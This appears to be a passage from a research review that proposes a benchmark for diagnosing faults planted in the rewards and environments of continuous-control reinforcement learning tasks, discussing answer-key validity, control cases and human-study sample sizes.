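None of these studies planted a fault in the reward of a continuous-control task and compared how well several tools found it. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) proposes the closest thing to a ready-made framework. It provides thousands of recorded runs from seven standard tasks, including CartPole and Pong, in which a program sometimes replaces the policy's action with another. Each recording comes with the type of fault, its probability at each step,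 and the seed for the starting state. A diagnosis algorithm has to work out which actions failed.

All seven tasks have discrete actions, and the faults occur after training, when the machine no longer carries out a sound policy's actions correctly. With an unusual strategy, the machine works as it should and the policy itself is odd. Much of the design would still carry over. A benchmark for HalfCheetah could introduce a faulty reward term, a missing fall rule or a coarse physics time step, vary the size of each fault, and train with several seeds for each.

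The answer key would need more care than in Natan and colleagues' benchmark, because a planted fault may not be the cause of what the controller does. Suppose researchers reverse the sign of HalfCheetah's control cost, so that large torques earn a bonus, but one that is tiny next to the reward for speed. If the trained runner flips onto its back, the noise used for exploration may be the cause, and a tool that correctly ignored the control cost would be marked wrong.

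Retraining can show how often this happens. Let $p_1$ be the share of controllers that show the strategy with the fault and $p_0$ the share without it. If the fault never prevents the strategy, then among the faulty controllers that show it, the share that would not have done so otherwise is

$$1-\frac{p_0}{p_1}.$$

With $p_1=80\%$ and $p_0=20\%$, this is 75%, so the fault would be the wrong answer for a quarter of the controllers, and nobody could tell which ones. The benchmark should therefore use faults that often produce a strategy and whose removal nearly always prevents it.

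The test should also include controllers with no fault in the reward or the environment, such as runners that ended up on their backs because of noise on the torques. Otherwise a tool that always named the reward as the cause would do well. Several faults should lead to similar movements, or the movement alone will reveal one of them, as it revealed the minus sign in Ms. Pacman. Whoever prepares the explanations must not know the fault, and each tool should have to find the revealing moments itself.

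One group of participants should get only a video and the reward code, since any engineer already has these. Suppose they find the fault 25% of the time and a useful tool raises this to 45%. If each person judged one controller, detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 90 people in each group. Between them, they would have to judge many different controllers, because 90 judgments of the same one would be weak evidence of how useful the tool is in general.

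Natan and colleagues also distinguish between identifying a faulty component and describing how it misbehaves. A reward benchmark could score both. "The posture term is wrong" would get some credit, and "the posture term measures height from the wrong point on the body" would get more, because an engineer could correct the code straight away. The benchmark should include retraining among the tools it tests and count the computing time against it.
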